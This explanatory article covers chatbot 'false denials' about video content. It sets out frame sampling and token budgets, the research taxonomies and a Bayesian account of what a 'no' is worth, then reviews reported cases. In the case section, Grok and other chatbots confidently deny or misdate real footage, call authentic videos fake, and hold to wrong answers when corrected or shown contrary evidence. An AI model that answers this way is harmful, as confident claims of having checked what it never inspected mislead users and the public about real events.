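# False Denials by Chatbots about What a Video Shows

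## What a chatbot receives when asked about a video

A false denial is a statement that something is absent from a source, or did not happen in it, when the source shows it. For example, a user asks whether an object or event appears in a video, and the chatbot firmly says it does not, although anyone who plays the video can see it. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video hallucination, defines the term as fluent, plausible text that contradicts the observable evidence in the input video. The chatbot's answer fits that definition, except that the definition assumes an input video, and a chatbot asked about a video may not have received one.

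In an invented example, a user pastes a link to a three-minute street video with music and no speech, and asks whether a red umbrella appears in it. The chatbot replies that there is no red umbrella in the video, but at 1:12 a woman carrying one crosses the background for about a second. The user has just seen her and wants to know how the chatbot could miss her. The explanation depends on what the model received, but the chatbot's reply can be worded the same way in every case.

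### From the clip to the answer

The model may have received only the question. If the user sent a link, the model got just the link's text unless other software fetched the video. A language model can still write a fluent reply without the video, but its "no" then rests on the wording of the question and whatever its training suggests about street videos, so whether it is right about the umbrella is a matter of luck.

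Many chatbots can search the web, which lets them find the text that accompanies a video. Techpoint Africa, a technology news site, wrote in January 2026 that ChatGPT with browsing switched on could retrieve a public video page's title, description, tags, upload date and channel name, but could not watch the video itself. This text is good evidence of the video's topic. However, it mentions an umbrella only if somebody thought to include it, so a description that doesn't mention one is almost no evidence that the video doesn't show one.

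A transcript is more misleading. It covers the whole video, so a chatbot can use it to summarise a lecture in the right order, sometimes with timestamps, and appear to have watched it. But a transcript records only speech. The umbrella clip has none, and even in a clip full of talk, the umbrella would appear in the transcript only if a speaker mentioned it.

A still image from 1:12 in the clip shows the umbrella, but stills from 1:10 and 1:14 do not. A model given only those last two could describe them accurately and still be wrong that the video shows no umbrella. How likely this is depends on how far apart the stills are and how long the umbrella stays in view.

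When a user uploads the whole file, the service usually chooses which stills the model receives, instead of the user. At 30 frames per second, a common recording speed, the umbrella clip holds 5,400 frames, and a model that accepts "video" typically receives a small fraction of them.

### How frames become tokens

A video model is a language model that can take frames or whole video files as input as well as text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Moment-Video*, a benchmark of questions about very brief events. The system turns sampled frames or short clips into visual tokens, keeps them in chronological order, and passes them to a language model trained to use them alongside text.

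The process starts with frame sampling, which selects a limited number of still images from the video. Most systems sample at a fixed number of frames per second (fps), and many also cap the total. When Liu and colleagues tested models that accept only images, they gave most of them one frame per second. If a clip yielded more frames than the cap allowed, they spaced the allowed number evenly over the whole clip. Under a cap of 64 frames, which they used in some comparisons, the three-minute umbrella clip would be reduced to one still every 2.8 seconds.

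Each still then goes through an image encoder, a neural network that converts small regions of a picture into lists of numbers. Each list is a visual token, the counterpart of the word fragments into which a language model divides text. Anthropic publishes the arithmetic for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, an undated page of developer documentation that lists Claude Fable 5.2 and so dates from November 2026 or later, each token covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, and an image costs

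⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ visual tokens,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A full high-definition frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels comes to 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. Claude models with a lower resolution limit first shrink the same frame to 1456 by 819 pixels, which leaves 1,560. If the umbrella measures 100 pixels each way, it fills an area of about thirteen blocks in the larger version and about seven in the smaller.

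Video usually gets far fewer tokens per frame. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models (undated, but later than the September 1, 2026 launch of a feature it covers) lists 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at the low resolution that is the default for video. The umbrella takes up half a percent of the picture. If tokens covered the frame evenly, it would get a little over one token at the higher setting and a third of a token at the lower. This is only a rough guide, since a token is a long list of numbers and can hold more than an average colour. However, Google also advises a higher resolution for fine text and small details.

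Chatbots receive only some of a video's frames because sending them all would use too many tokens. At one frame per second and low resolution, the umbrella clip takes 11,880 tokens for pictures (180 frames at 66 tokens each) plus 32 tokens per second for sound, or about 17,600 in total. Sending all 5,400 frames at 258 tokens each would take about 1.4 million, more than the one-million-token capacity Google gives for its long-context models.

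The language model receives one long sequence containing the tokens of the frames in order, with timestamps in Gemini's case, and the tokens of the question. It writes its answer piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. It produces "there is no red umbrella" the same way it produces any other sentence. In this basic design, no separate detector searches the frames for red umbrellas and reports whether it found one, and the answer doesn't come with a list of the frames it is based on.

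### What the products accept

Google's Gemini models take video directly. Developers can upload a file or pass a link to a public YouTube video, but private and unlisted videos don't work. Google's documentation doesn't describe the reply a user gets after pasting an unlisted link. By default, Gemini receives one frame per second, though developers can change this rate. Google warns that the default may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes.

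On September 1, 2026, Doshi and Lučić (2026) announced in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* a mode in which the model decides which parts of a video to load, at what speed, and whether as frames, sound or transcript. The mode is one of the tools for looking at a video again, and it exists partly because one frame per second easily misses split-second changes. It also makes it harder to know what the model received, because the model leaves some material unloaded. Google reports that this cuts token use by up to 88 percent on long videos. Gemini can now answer from the transcript alone, which would be enough for most questions about a lecture but no help with the umbrella. Doshi and Lučić said the mode was available to developers and would reach the Gemini app "soon" and YouTube's own question feature "in the coming months", so Gemini may have processed the same clip differently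 for two people who asked about it that autumn.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, in a version from about late August 2026, says that ChatGPT accepts video files as attachments, including on free plans. But *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 developer page for what was then its most capable model, says that the model takes text and images and lists video and audio as "Not supported". Both can be true if software in ChatGPT cuts the file into stills, and perhaps makes a transcript, before the model receives anything. OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT processes the video. The FAQ says only that ChatGPT "may use tools" on an uploaded video, and that it may not analyze all of it or interpret the sound accurately. Developers who use GPT-6 Astra directly have to extract the frames and send them as images.

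OpenAI also makes video upload depend on platform, upload method and account. For example, in *Add native MP4/video analysis to ChatGPT* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, a user reports that screen recordings uploaded normally until August 17, 2026. By August 21 they all failed, including one two seconds long, though screenshots in the same conversation still uploaded. A user in that position might well send a few screenshots instead and keep referring to "the video". The help page covers only attached files, not links. In an older forum post, *Bug Report*, from 2025 or earlier, a user says that ChatGPT could not open YouTube or Google Photos links, so they had to describe the footage in words. This is one person's account, and it is too old to establish what ChatGPT does with links now.

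Claude works from still images. Anthropic lists four image formats, including GIF, but Claude uses only the first frame of an animation. A user who converts the umbrella clip to an animated GIF therefore shows Claude a single picture of the street, seventy-two seconds before the woman arrives. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, an undated help page for the app, lists documents and images as accepted uploads but no video formats. The app takes up to 20 images per message, enough for one evenly spaced still every nine seconds of the umbrella clip. Developers can send up to 600 images per request with most models, enough for the whole clip at three frames per second.

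Developers can let xAI's Grok search posts on the social network X, but the option that lets it watch videos in those posts is off by default, according to xAI's *X Search* documentation, last updated on October 10, 2026. The option works only in the X search tool, not in Grok's general web search. If the umbrella clip is in a post on X and the developer hasn't turned the option on, Grok can find the post, read its text and replies, and answer with the post cited as its source, all without receiving any frames of the video. The citation shows only that Grok retrieved the post. The documentation covers the developer tool, and the setting in the Grok app may be different.

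Of the four companies, only Google gives a default frame rate in these documents.

### Why the route stays hidden

Someone using a chat app sees a sentence and perhaps a progress message, but developers see more. In Gemini's newer mode, the response contains an entry for every segment or transcript the model requested, and Google tells developers to look for these entries to confirm that the mode was active. The entries in Google's sample response contain an identifier and a signature, but nothing that distinguishes a transcript from a set of frames. That information appears only in the optional summaries of the model's reasoning. xAI returns the name of each search function Grok called and the number of posts it fetched.

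Even researchers who control the input can't tell exactly what the model receives. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models count events in simple synthetic videos. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash one frame per second and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B two, but they specify that these are the rates they supplied and that the internal processing is undocumented. For several models in the *Moment-Video* tests, Liu and colleagues could enter only "default" as the input setting, meaning that the provider had processed the video in its own way.

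The model has little more information than the user about which parts of the video were left out. Its input includes the 180 frames but no note about the other 5,220 unless a developer adds one. In some set-ups it has a partial record, because timestamps let it infer the spacing of its frames or because its context includes its own requests for segments, but in others it has no record at all. If the user asks "Did you actually watch it?", the model generates the answer as it does any other text, and that answer may not match what the software did.

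A model can also lose access to a video in the middle of a conversation. Some applications built on Gemini resend the whole exchange with every new question. If the developer leaves out the entries that hold the video's content, the model doesn't receive the video, and Google notes that the system currently returns no error. If the umbrella user objects, "Look again at 1:12," such an application could send the request without any of the video's frames, and the model's second "no" would sound the same as its first.

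A retrieval system can also deliver the wrong material. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an undated user report on Google's developer forum, Lalitmehta describes pasting a YouTube link that opened a podcast about the businessman Vijay Mallya. Gemini summarised a different video, about starting an AI agency, and maintained that the user was mistaken. The user got the podcast each time they checked the link, from both India and the Netherlands, and concluded that Google's systems held a corrupted entry for that video. A forum member who tried the same prompt got the right video, and later the user could no longer reproduce the fault either. If the account is accurate, Gemini and the user were each describing the video they had received. But the evidence for a retrieval fault was a video title in the chat that the user took for an internal log. A model can write text that looks like a log, so the report does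 not establish whether Gemini received the wrong video or invented one.

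## How a false denial differs from an ordinary factual error

"There is no red umbrella in this video" is one of many false things a chatbot could say about the umbrella clip. The table lists it alongside four other kinds of error, with an invented reply for each.

| Error | Reply about the umbrella clip | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | "There is no red umbrella in this video." | A woman carries one across the background at 1:12. |
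| Fabrication | "A cyclist rides past the musicians." | No cyclist appears. |
| Omission | A summary that covers the musicians and the shops, and nothing else | The umbrella appears too. |
| Misidentification | "A woman walks past with a red kite." | The kite is the umbrella. |
| Wrong remembered fact | "The city closed this street to cars in 1994." | The city closed it in 1987. |

Anyone can check most of these replies by playing the clip. The exception is the date, which the chatbot produced from its training and the user would have to look up elsewhere.

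Omission is usually the mildest error. Readers know that every summary leaves out nearly everything in a video, so if a summary doesn't mention an umbrella, they have little reason to think the video doesn't show one. If the chatbot falsely denies that there is an umbrella, they have a reason to think so and may stop looking.

The categories can overlap. If the model mistakes the umbrella for a kite and the user then asks whether there is an umbrella, the model will probably answer "no", which is a false denial caused by a misidentification. Abstention, such as "I can't tell from these frames", is not an error of this kind because it makes no claim about what the clip contains.

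### How researchers classify denials

Most researchers define hallucination as content that a model invents. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it for video captions, counting a hallucination whenever a caption contains an object noun or action verb for something that isn't in the video. If a clip shows a red umbrella, the false denial "There is no red umbrella" contains no hallucination by this rule, because the umbrella is in the video. The paper's separate coverage score rewards words that a caption shares with a reference caption, so the denial could earn credit for mentioning the umbrella. This hardly matters for captions, which rarely list what a video lacks, but the definition doesn't carry over to a chatbot that answers questions.

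*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a category called "existence hallucination" in its taxonomy, but the category covers only objects that the model adds. The example is a model that reports inflammation in a normal medical image. The category doesn't cover the error of overlooking real inflammation and calling the image clear.

Huang and colleagues define video hallucination broadly enough to include false denials, but neither of their two classes fits them well. In "dynamic distortion", the model detects the right people and things but gets their order, duration, number or identity wrong. In "content fabrication", its expectations or the soundtrack lead it to make a claim that nothing in the picture supports. A model that falsely denies that the video shows the umbrella has neither detected it nor added anything. One could class the denial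 as fabrication if expectation produced it, but the label would be misleading.

*Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) separates missed objects from invented ones because a known correction method made LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, miss fewer objects but invent more. However, the paper uses "omission" both for a caption that never mentions a spoon that a person in the image is holding and for the answer "no" to "Is there a spoon in the image?", although only the "no" is a false statement.

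Medical researchers have distinguished false denials from other errors more carefully, perhaps because a wrong "no" in a patient's record can do obvious harm. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare notes written by GPT-4 with transcripts of the consultations. They put output that negates a clinically relevant fact in its own class, "negation", and counted omissions separately. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 contained hallucinations, and 56 of those were negations. Negations worried them most, because a reader without the full consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. GPT-4 is too old for us to infer much about current models from these rates, but the classification is still useful. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026), a study of discharge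 summaries for newborns in intensive care, uses a similar scheme of omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. A false denial would be a contradiction, because the summary disagrees with the chart about an item they both address.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the most general definition in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They count as a hallucination any claim that is false according to a chosen reference, and they ask evaluators to state the reference and how much of it the model could see. This definition covers a false denial even when the model saw nothing. In the umbrella case, "there is no red umbrella" is false of the whole clip but true of twenty stills that all happen to miss the umbrella. The user asked about the clip, so the clip is the right reference. The model could truthfully have made a different claim, "None of the frames I received shows a red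 umbrella."

Models also affirm too much, so researchers have good reason to worry about invented content. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, collected clips in which the setting suggests an action that never happens, such as a person holding a marker at a board without writing. They tested 20 models, mostly small and open. Most of the models recognised more than 90 percent of the actions that did occur, but the best model chose the right answer for only 51.5 percent of the clips where the suggested action was missing. Still images can produce the same error. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on pictures with an essential part removed, and no model correctly reported the part as not visible more than 75 percent of the time. A chatbot that said "no" less often would make more of these mistakes.

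### Why absence takes more evidence than presence

A single still from 1:12 can show that the clip contains a red umbrella, but no single still can rule the umbrella out, because it could be in any of the others. Field biologists have the same problem. *Inferring the absence of a species*, a study of three European snakes, starts from the observation that a biologist can confirm a species' presence outright but can only infer its absence with some probability. It then calculates how many unsuccessful visits a biologist needs to make before assuming that the snakes aren't there.

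Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, test models that check proposed answers against a video. Some of the wrong answers are event-denial statements, which say that the event asked about never occurs in the video. A model can reject such a statement by finding the event once, but it would have to search the whole video to accept the statement with good reason.

Some things take a more thorough search to rule out than others. Snow covering the street would be visible in nearly every frame, so a single still would be almost enough to rule it out. Ruling out an umbrella that might appear for only one second requires closely spaced frames.

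A searcher must also know how good the search was before concluding that something is absent. The psychologist Matan Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that to represent something as absent, people must know that they would know if it were present. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of human vision, adds that people can detect a thing's presence from what reaches their senses, but must infer its absence from how likely they would have been to notice it. A chatbot often can't make that inference well, because its input may contain no record of the frames that the software left out.

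A false denial about a video differs from an ordinary factual error mainly in what the chatbot needs to answer correctly. If a chatbot is asked about a video of a city street and wrongly gives 1994 as the year the street closed to cars, its training left it with a wrong date or none, and better knowledge of the city would correct the mistake. But general knowledge can't establish whether a woman with an umbrella crosses the street at 1:12 in the video. The chatbot has to search the video for her, and its denial can be wrong simply because it didn't search.

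Some evidence suggests that models search differently from people before answering "no". Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether a picture contained a red letter T among other letters, and used the length of their written reasoning as a rough measure of effort. In an earlier human experiment on the same kind of search, with coloured bars instead of letters, each added item slowed people by 25.7 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present, since they had to check more items to rule the target out. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, writing 2.9 extra tokens per added letter when the T was absent and 5.0 when it was present. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern as GPT-5.5 but wrote very little in either case.

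The reversal does not occur in every case: when Wick used a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 spent more effort when the target was absent, as people do. Both models answered about 98 percent of the most crowded red-T pictures correctly, so spending less effort on absent targets did little harm there. When models made mistakes, they nearly always missed a T that was present. These pictures showed every letter, but a video model may never receive the relevant frame.

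### How much a "no" is worth

The value of a "no" depends on two numbers. The prior, p, is the chance that the element is in the video before the model has looked. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the model would notice the element if the video contained it, which covers both receiving the right frame and recognising what is in it. If the model never sees things that aren't there, then

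P(absent | not noticed) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − d)).

The numerator is the chance that the umbrella is absent. The denominator is the total chance that the model notices no umbrella, either because it is absent or because the model misses it. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues give an equivalent formula for wildlife surveys, derived from Bayes' theorem, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*. McBride and Smith (2011) discuss the same quantity, which they call "negative predictive value", in *Comparing two methods of calculating the probability of absence*.

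Counting clips makes the formula easier to follow. If 500 of 1,000 clips show a red umbrella and a model notices one umbrella in ten, it notices 50 umbrellas and misses 450. It also notices no umbrella in the 500 clips without one. The model therefore notices no umbrella in 950 clips, and 500 of these have none, so the probability that the umbrella is absent when the model doesn't notice one is 500/950, or about 0.53. Other values work out as follows.

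| Prior | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The lower row is for a user who reports having seen the umbrella. Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 assumes that the user is four times as likely to report the umbrella when the video shows it as when it doesn't, which is fairly modest trust in someone who has just played the clip.

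When d = 0, the result is always 1 − p, so the answer only restates the prior. This applies to a model that received only a link, and to one that produces a mirage, a confident description of an image or video it never received.

A detection probability of 0.1 is realistic for the umbrella clip. If a user sends twenty stills, one every nine seconds, the chance that one of them catches an umbrella visible for one second is about 0.11. With 64 evenly spaced stills, it is about 0.36. Even if the model never overlooks an umbrella in a frame it receives, finding none in those 64 stills raises the probability of absence from 0.50 to only 0.61. This is still some evidence of absence. According to an essay on the site Read the Sequences, how strongly a failure to observe something suggests its absence depends on how likely we were to observe it if it was there.

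The philosopher Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to a stricter version of this idea, in which missing evidence counts only when researchers strongly expected to find it. He argues that geologists who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence, yet they use its absence as a productive starting point for investigating related hypotheses. A chatbot that can request more of a video could do something similar. If it finds no umbrella in twenty stills, it has good reason to load more frames before denying that there is one.

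A confident "no" therefore implies a high detection probability, d. To be 95 percent sure that the umbrella is absent, a model with a prior of 0.5 needs a d of about 0.95. Once the user reports having seen the umbrella, the required d rises to about 0.99, so the model can miss no more than one umbrella in 76.

Repeated searches can raise d only if they are independent. Wintle and colleagues consider a species that a single survey detects half the time when it is present. The probability that six independent surveys would all miss it is 1.6 percent. They warn against reading that figure as the chance that the species is present after six failed surveys, which also depends on the prior. That chance is 0.5 percent if the species lives at a quarter of such sites and 4.6 percent if it lives at three quarters. A chatbot that checks the same twenty stills again is not making an independent search.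 If the umbrella appears only between those stills, d stays at zero however many times the chatbot checks them.

The formula assumes no false sightings, which is safer for some questions than for others. Wick found almost no false sightings with letters, but Abdullah and colleagues found that models often affirm actions that never happen. False sightings make a "no" less informative. If a model reported umbrellas equally often in clips with and without them, its "no" would again leave the prior unchanged.

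A "no" can also be correct by accident. Suppose the woman had left her umbrella at home, and a chatbot that received only the link said there was no umbrella. Liu and colleagues would not count this true answer as a hallucination, but it would have the same defect as the false denial, because the chatbot would have said no whether or not the video showed an umbrella.

Weng and Huang designed a test that exposes such answers. They made pairs of simple videos, showing shuffled cups or flipped switches, with identical first and last frames. For both videos in a pair, the model chose between the same two accounts of what happened, each of which was right for only one video. Answering without written reasoning, four open models (Qwen3-VL-32B, GLM-4.5V, InternVL3.5-38B and Molmo2-8B) were right about 49 to 53 percent of single videos. They got both videos in a pair right only 2 to 9 percent of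 the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from independent guessing. They usually gave the same answer to both videos, which made one answer right and the other wrong. A similar test for the umbrella would use two versions of the clip, one with the woman edited out. A model that answers "no" to both is right about the edited version, but its answer doesn't depend on whether the umbrella is there.

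### When a denial from expectation is reasonable

People often deny things without checking, and they are often right to. A sensible person asked whether a live dinosaur appears in last night's news says no without watching it. Under the formula, if the prior probability of presence is one in 10,000, the probability of absence is 0.9999 even with d = 0, so a search would add almost nothing.

The same reasoning seems to excuse many less obvious denials. Most things a person could name are absent from any given three-minute clip. If red umbrellas appear in one in twenty street videos, a chatbot that always said there were none, without seeing any video, would be right 95 percent of the time.

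But that figure is for street videos picked at random, and users have reasons for asking about particular things. The umbrella user asked because she had seen the umbrella. Others ask because a friend mentioned something or because they half noticed it themselves. The things people ask about are therefore more likely to be in the video than things in general, so the prior should be higher.

Expectations are also least reliable for surprising events, which are often the ones people want to check. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) spliced clips from one video into another. Most of the video models they tested left out real events or invented others, which the researchers attribute to a preference for a coherent story. An event that doesn't fit its surroundings may be rare in videos generally, but its rarity is no evidence against it in a video that shows it.

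The dinosaur denial is reasonable because the prior is tiny and the question does little to raise it. If the user means any dinosaur, not just a live one, the prior is far higher, because news programmes show museum skeletons and film trailers. The user might also insist on having seen a live one. If that report were a thousand times more likely with a dinosaur in the clip than without, it would raise the probability from one in 10,000 to about 9 percent. The chatbot could still doubt the user, and might ask whether the dinosaur was an animation, but it would need to look at the clip before flatly denying that a dinosaur was there.

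Even when a chatbot's expectations justify doubt, its wording matters. "A live dinosaur in a news clip is very unlikely, but I haven't seen this one" is accurate with d = 0, but it is also partly an abstention, which many tests score no better than a wrong answer. "There is no dinosaur in the video" may well be true, but it suggests to the user that the chatbot has checked.

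## Cases in which chatbots denied or misdescribed real footage

Most publicly reported cases involve Grok, because X users can tag it under a post and it replies in public, where journalists can read the answer. People do this especially during breaking news. The Irish public broadcaster RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran, from a daily average of 1.27 million. Conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are mostly private, so the reported cases don't show that Grok makes more such mistakes than those chatbots do.

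Few of the reported cases exactly match the umbrella example. People tend to ask where a viral video comes from or whether it is real, and most of the reported mistakes are about those questions. Watching the clip often isn't enough to answer them, so fact-checkers have had to use outside evidence.

### Visible details

rdnewsNOW's *X's AI chatbot claims Carney isn't PM, Russian video set in Toronto* (2025), a Canadian Press report, describes the closest match to the umbrella case. A user asked Grok to verify the location of a video of hospital workers restraining and hitting a patient in a lift, and Grok said it showed an incident at Toronto General Hospital in May 2020. When another user asked why the uniforms had Russian writing on them, Grok replied that they were the standard green attire of the hospital's security staff and that the event was "fully Canadian". This implied that there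 was no Russian writing, though Grok did not say so outright. A reverse image search turned up Russian news stories from August 2021 that placed the assault in the city of Yaroslavl, where a psychiatric hospital had fired two employees over it. Grok corrected itself after several more prompts.

After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misdescribed a clip in which a man named Ahmed al Ahmed wrests a gun from one of the attackers. Grok called it an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park, possibly to trim it, and suggested that it might be staged. *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, an Agence France-Presse report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, calls the clip verified but doesn't give the user's question or say whether Grok withdrew the reply. Grok also said that another scene from the attack came from Cyclone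 Alfred, a storm earlier that year, and didn't acknowledge that the footage showed the shooting until a user pressed it to re-evaluate.

Grok sometimes mentioned a detail that contradicted its answer and explained it away. In March 2026, after Israeli strikes on Tehran, a video showed fire burning in drainage channels along a boulevard. When users asked about the video, Grok told them it showed the 2017 Skirball Fire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer in light of a community note, a correction that X users write and attach to a post. Grok repeated its answer and described the video as having "edited Persian signs", treating good evidence that the video was not from Los Angeles as evidence of tampering. RTÉ calls the Tehran video real without explaining how anyone verified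 it, and reports no correction by Grok.

### Real footage called fake

In September 2025 a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah, and videos of the shooting spread on X. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that one user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived, and Grok said he would survive "easily". When another user objected that the shot had hit Kirk in the neck, Grok called the video a "meme edit" with added effects and said Kirk was fine. Another reply noted that news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, yet still called the video a "meme". By the next morning Grok accepted that Kirk was dead but still referred to an "unrelated" meme video. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, also reports that Grok called authentic footage satirical, and that the X account of another chatbot, Perplexity,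 said Kirk had never been shot.

Grok's answers about Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were less consistent. In March 2026, amid rumours of his death, users claimed that a frame from his press conference showed six fingers on one hand. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok agreed and called the extra finger a classic AI flaw. But Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand throughout the speech, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grok had therefore denied that the footage was real because of a detail that wasn't in it.

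Netanyahu then posted a video of himself ordering coffee. NDTV reported that Grok told a user it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake. Grok argued that he would not discuss classified operations in a public café and that nobody had reported such an event. Three expert teams examined the video for Chowdhury and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Tuquero matched the café's beams and shelves to earlier footage of its interior, and GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no signs of manipulation. Two researchers at Northwestern University analysed the Netanyahu videos and got mixed results, so detection software alone would have left some doubt.

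On March 17 Netanyahu posted another video, which showed him meeting the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee. NDTV reports that Grok told one user the video was satirical AI-generated content and told another it was authentic. The correct reply cited natural walking, consistent shadows and lip movements that matched the speech. Huckabee responded to Grok's incorrect reply, saying that he had been there.

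A chatbot made the same kind of error about a still photograph that month, after a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. When a user asked Grok whether a photo of the scene was real, it repeatedly said the photo was AI-generated. *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traced the photo to a street near the station and matched its details to other pictures of the fire.

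### Wrong places and dates

Grok also gave the wrong location for a video of the Glasgow fire. A Turkish-language account had posted it with a caption saying it showed firefighting in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When a user asked "what do you think about it?", Grok said it showed firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building, and that this fitted reports of missile debris. It later described the same video as a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. Full Fact matched the clip to a video from Glasgow that the BBC had also used, and reports that Grok eventually apologised for its mistake.

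ChatGPT and Gemini made similar errors when Full Fact asked them about the video. ChatGPT said it matched footage of a fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv that an Israeli outlet had posted on October 26, 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro also said it was old footage from October 2024. Models from three companies gave the same wrong year for a video of a burning building in Glasgow, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They may have drawn on a shared written source, such as an article about an earlier fire, though Full Fact doesn't identify one.

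Grok gave three incompatible accounts of a video from Minab, in southern Iran, where a strike hit a primary school on February 28, 2026. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, Chandra (2026) quotes a user who asked Grok for the video's precise time and location. Grok answered that it showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. When another user demanded proof, Grok linked to a 2014 news report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. When challenged, it said that the two videos matched exactly, down to a silver car, and that there had been no US-Israeli strike on an Iranian school.

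Within a day Grok was telling other users that the video showed a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul. Later it correctly told some users that the footage was recent and came from Minab, explaining the change as "just updating on verification". The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to coordinates in Minab, and the BBC had verified clips of the explosion. According to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), a review of Grok's answers during the war, Grok also said that photographs of graves dug for the victims were from Jakarta.

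In September 2025 Grok misidentified a video posted by London's Metropolitan Police, which showed a crowd at that day's "Unite the Kingdom" rally. When a user asked when and where it was filmed, Grok said it appeared to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on September 26, 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) identified a statue in the video that stands on Whitehall, about five minutes' walk from the square. The police said the footage was filmed on the afternoon of the rally and published a labelled comparison to confirm the location. Grok had given many other users the right date, and it later acknowledged the mistake.

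### Data hidden in the file

Content credentials are data attached to a file that record how it was made, and they don't appear on screen. OpenAI's video generator Sora adds them to its output. *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, describes a small test from January 2026. The reporter found that Sora's download button kept the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. He confirmed both results with the official verification tool. He then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, about a clip that had credentials, and it confidently said it could find none. The article reports no follow-up question, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have changed its answer.

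ChatGPT's statement about the file was false, but it wasn't a denial of real footage, because this video was AI-generated. Watching the clip more carefully would not have helped. If ChatGPT's software passed the model only still images, the credentials would not have reached it, and the accurate answer would have been "I can't read this file's credentials."

### Whether the chatbot inspected the footage

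Outside observers rarely know what input the chatbot received in these cases. A reply that mentions a silver car or a street sign doesn't prove the chatbot received a frame showing one.

The wording of a chatbot's reply occasionally suggests where its error came from. In October 2025, X users claimed that footage of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had aired it on October 18, 2025, and found similar views from other stations. Some of Grok's replies repeated the false date from a proposed community note, which an AI system had written and X had not approved. Grok probably relied on the note for those replies, whether or not it also received the video.

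DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) shows that the quality of Grok's answers also depended partly on text other people had written, in this case a helpful community note. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, examined 312 of Grok's replies to questions about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Before the note appeared, 31 percent of the replies wrongly said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within a minute of its earliest known appearance and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake.

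At least one error looks more like a misreading of the picture. RTÉ reports that Grok said a real video from Tehran was filmed in Italy because it "clearly shows Italian tricolor flags". Iran's flag has the same three colours, so Grok may have received frames with Iranian flags and mistaken the flags for Italian ones.

### Full Fact's trial

The incidents above are known because somebody noticed a mistake, so they can't show how often chatbots get such questions right. From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several chatbots just before publishing their article. They asked again afterwards to see whether the article had improved the answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all through the companies' developer interfaces.

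Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. A single entry can cover mistakes by several models. The 33 earlier entries fall into these groups.

| Type of error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting fake, edited or fictional material as real | 16 | ChatGPT took a video-game clip of a fighter jet for real footage. |
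| Giving real video the wrong place, date or event | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok took Spanish football fans for protesters in Albania. |
| Calling real video AI-generated | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro said this of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. |
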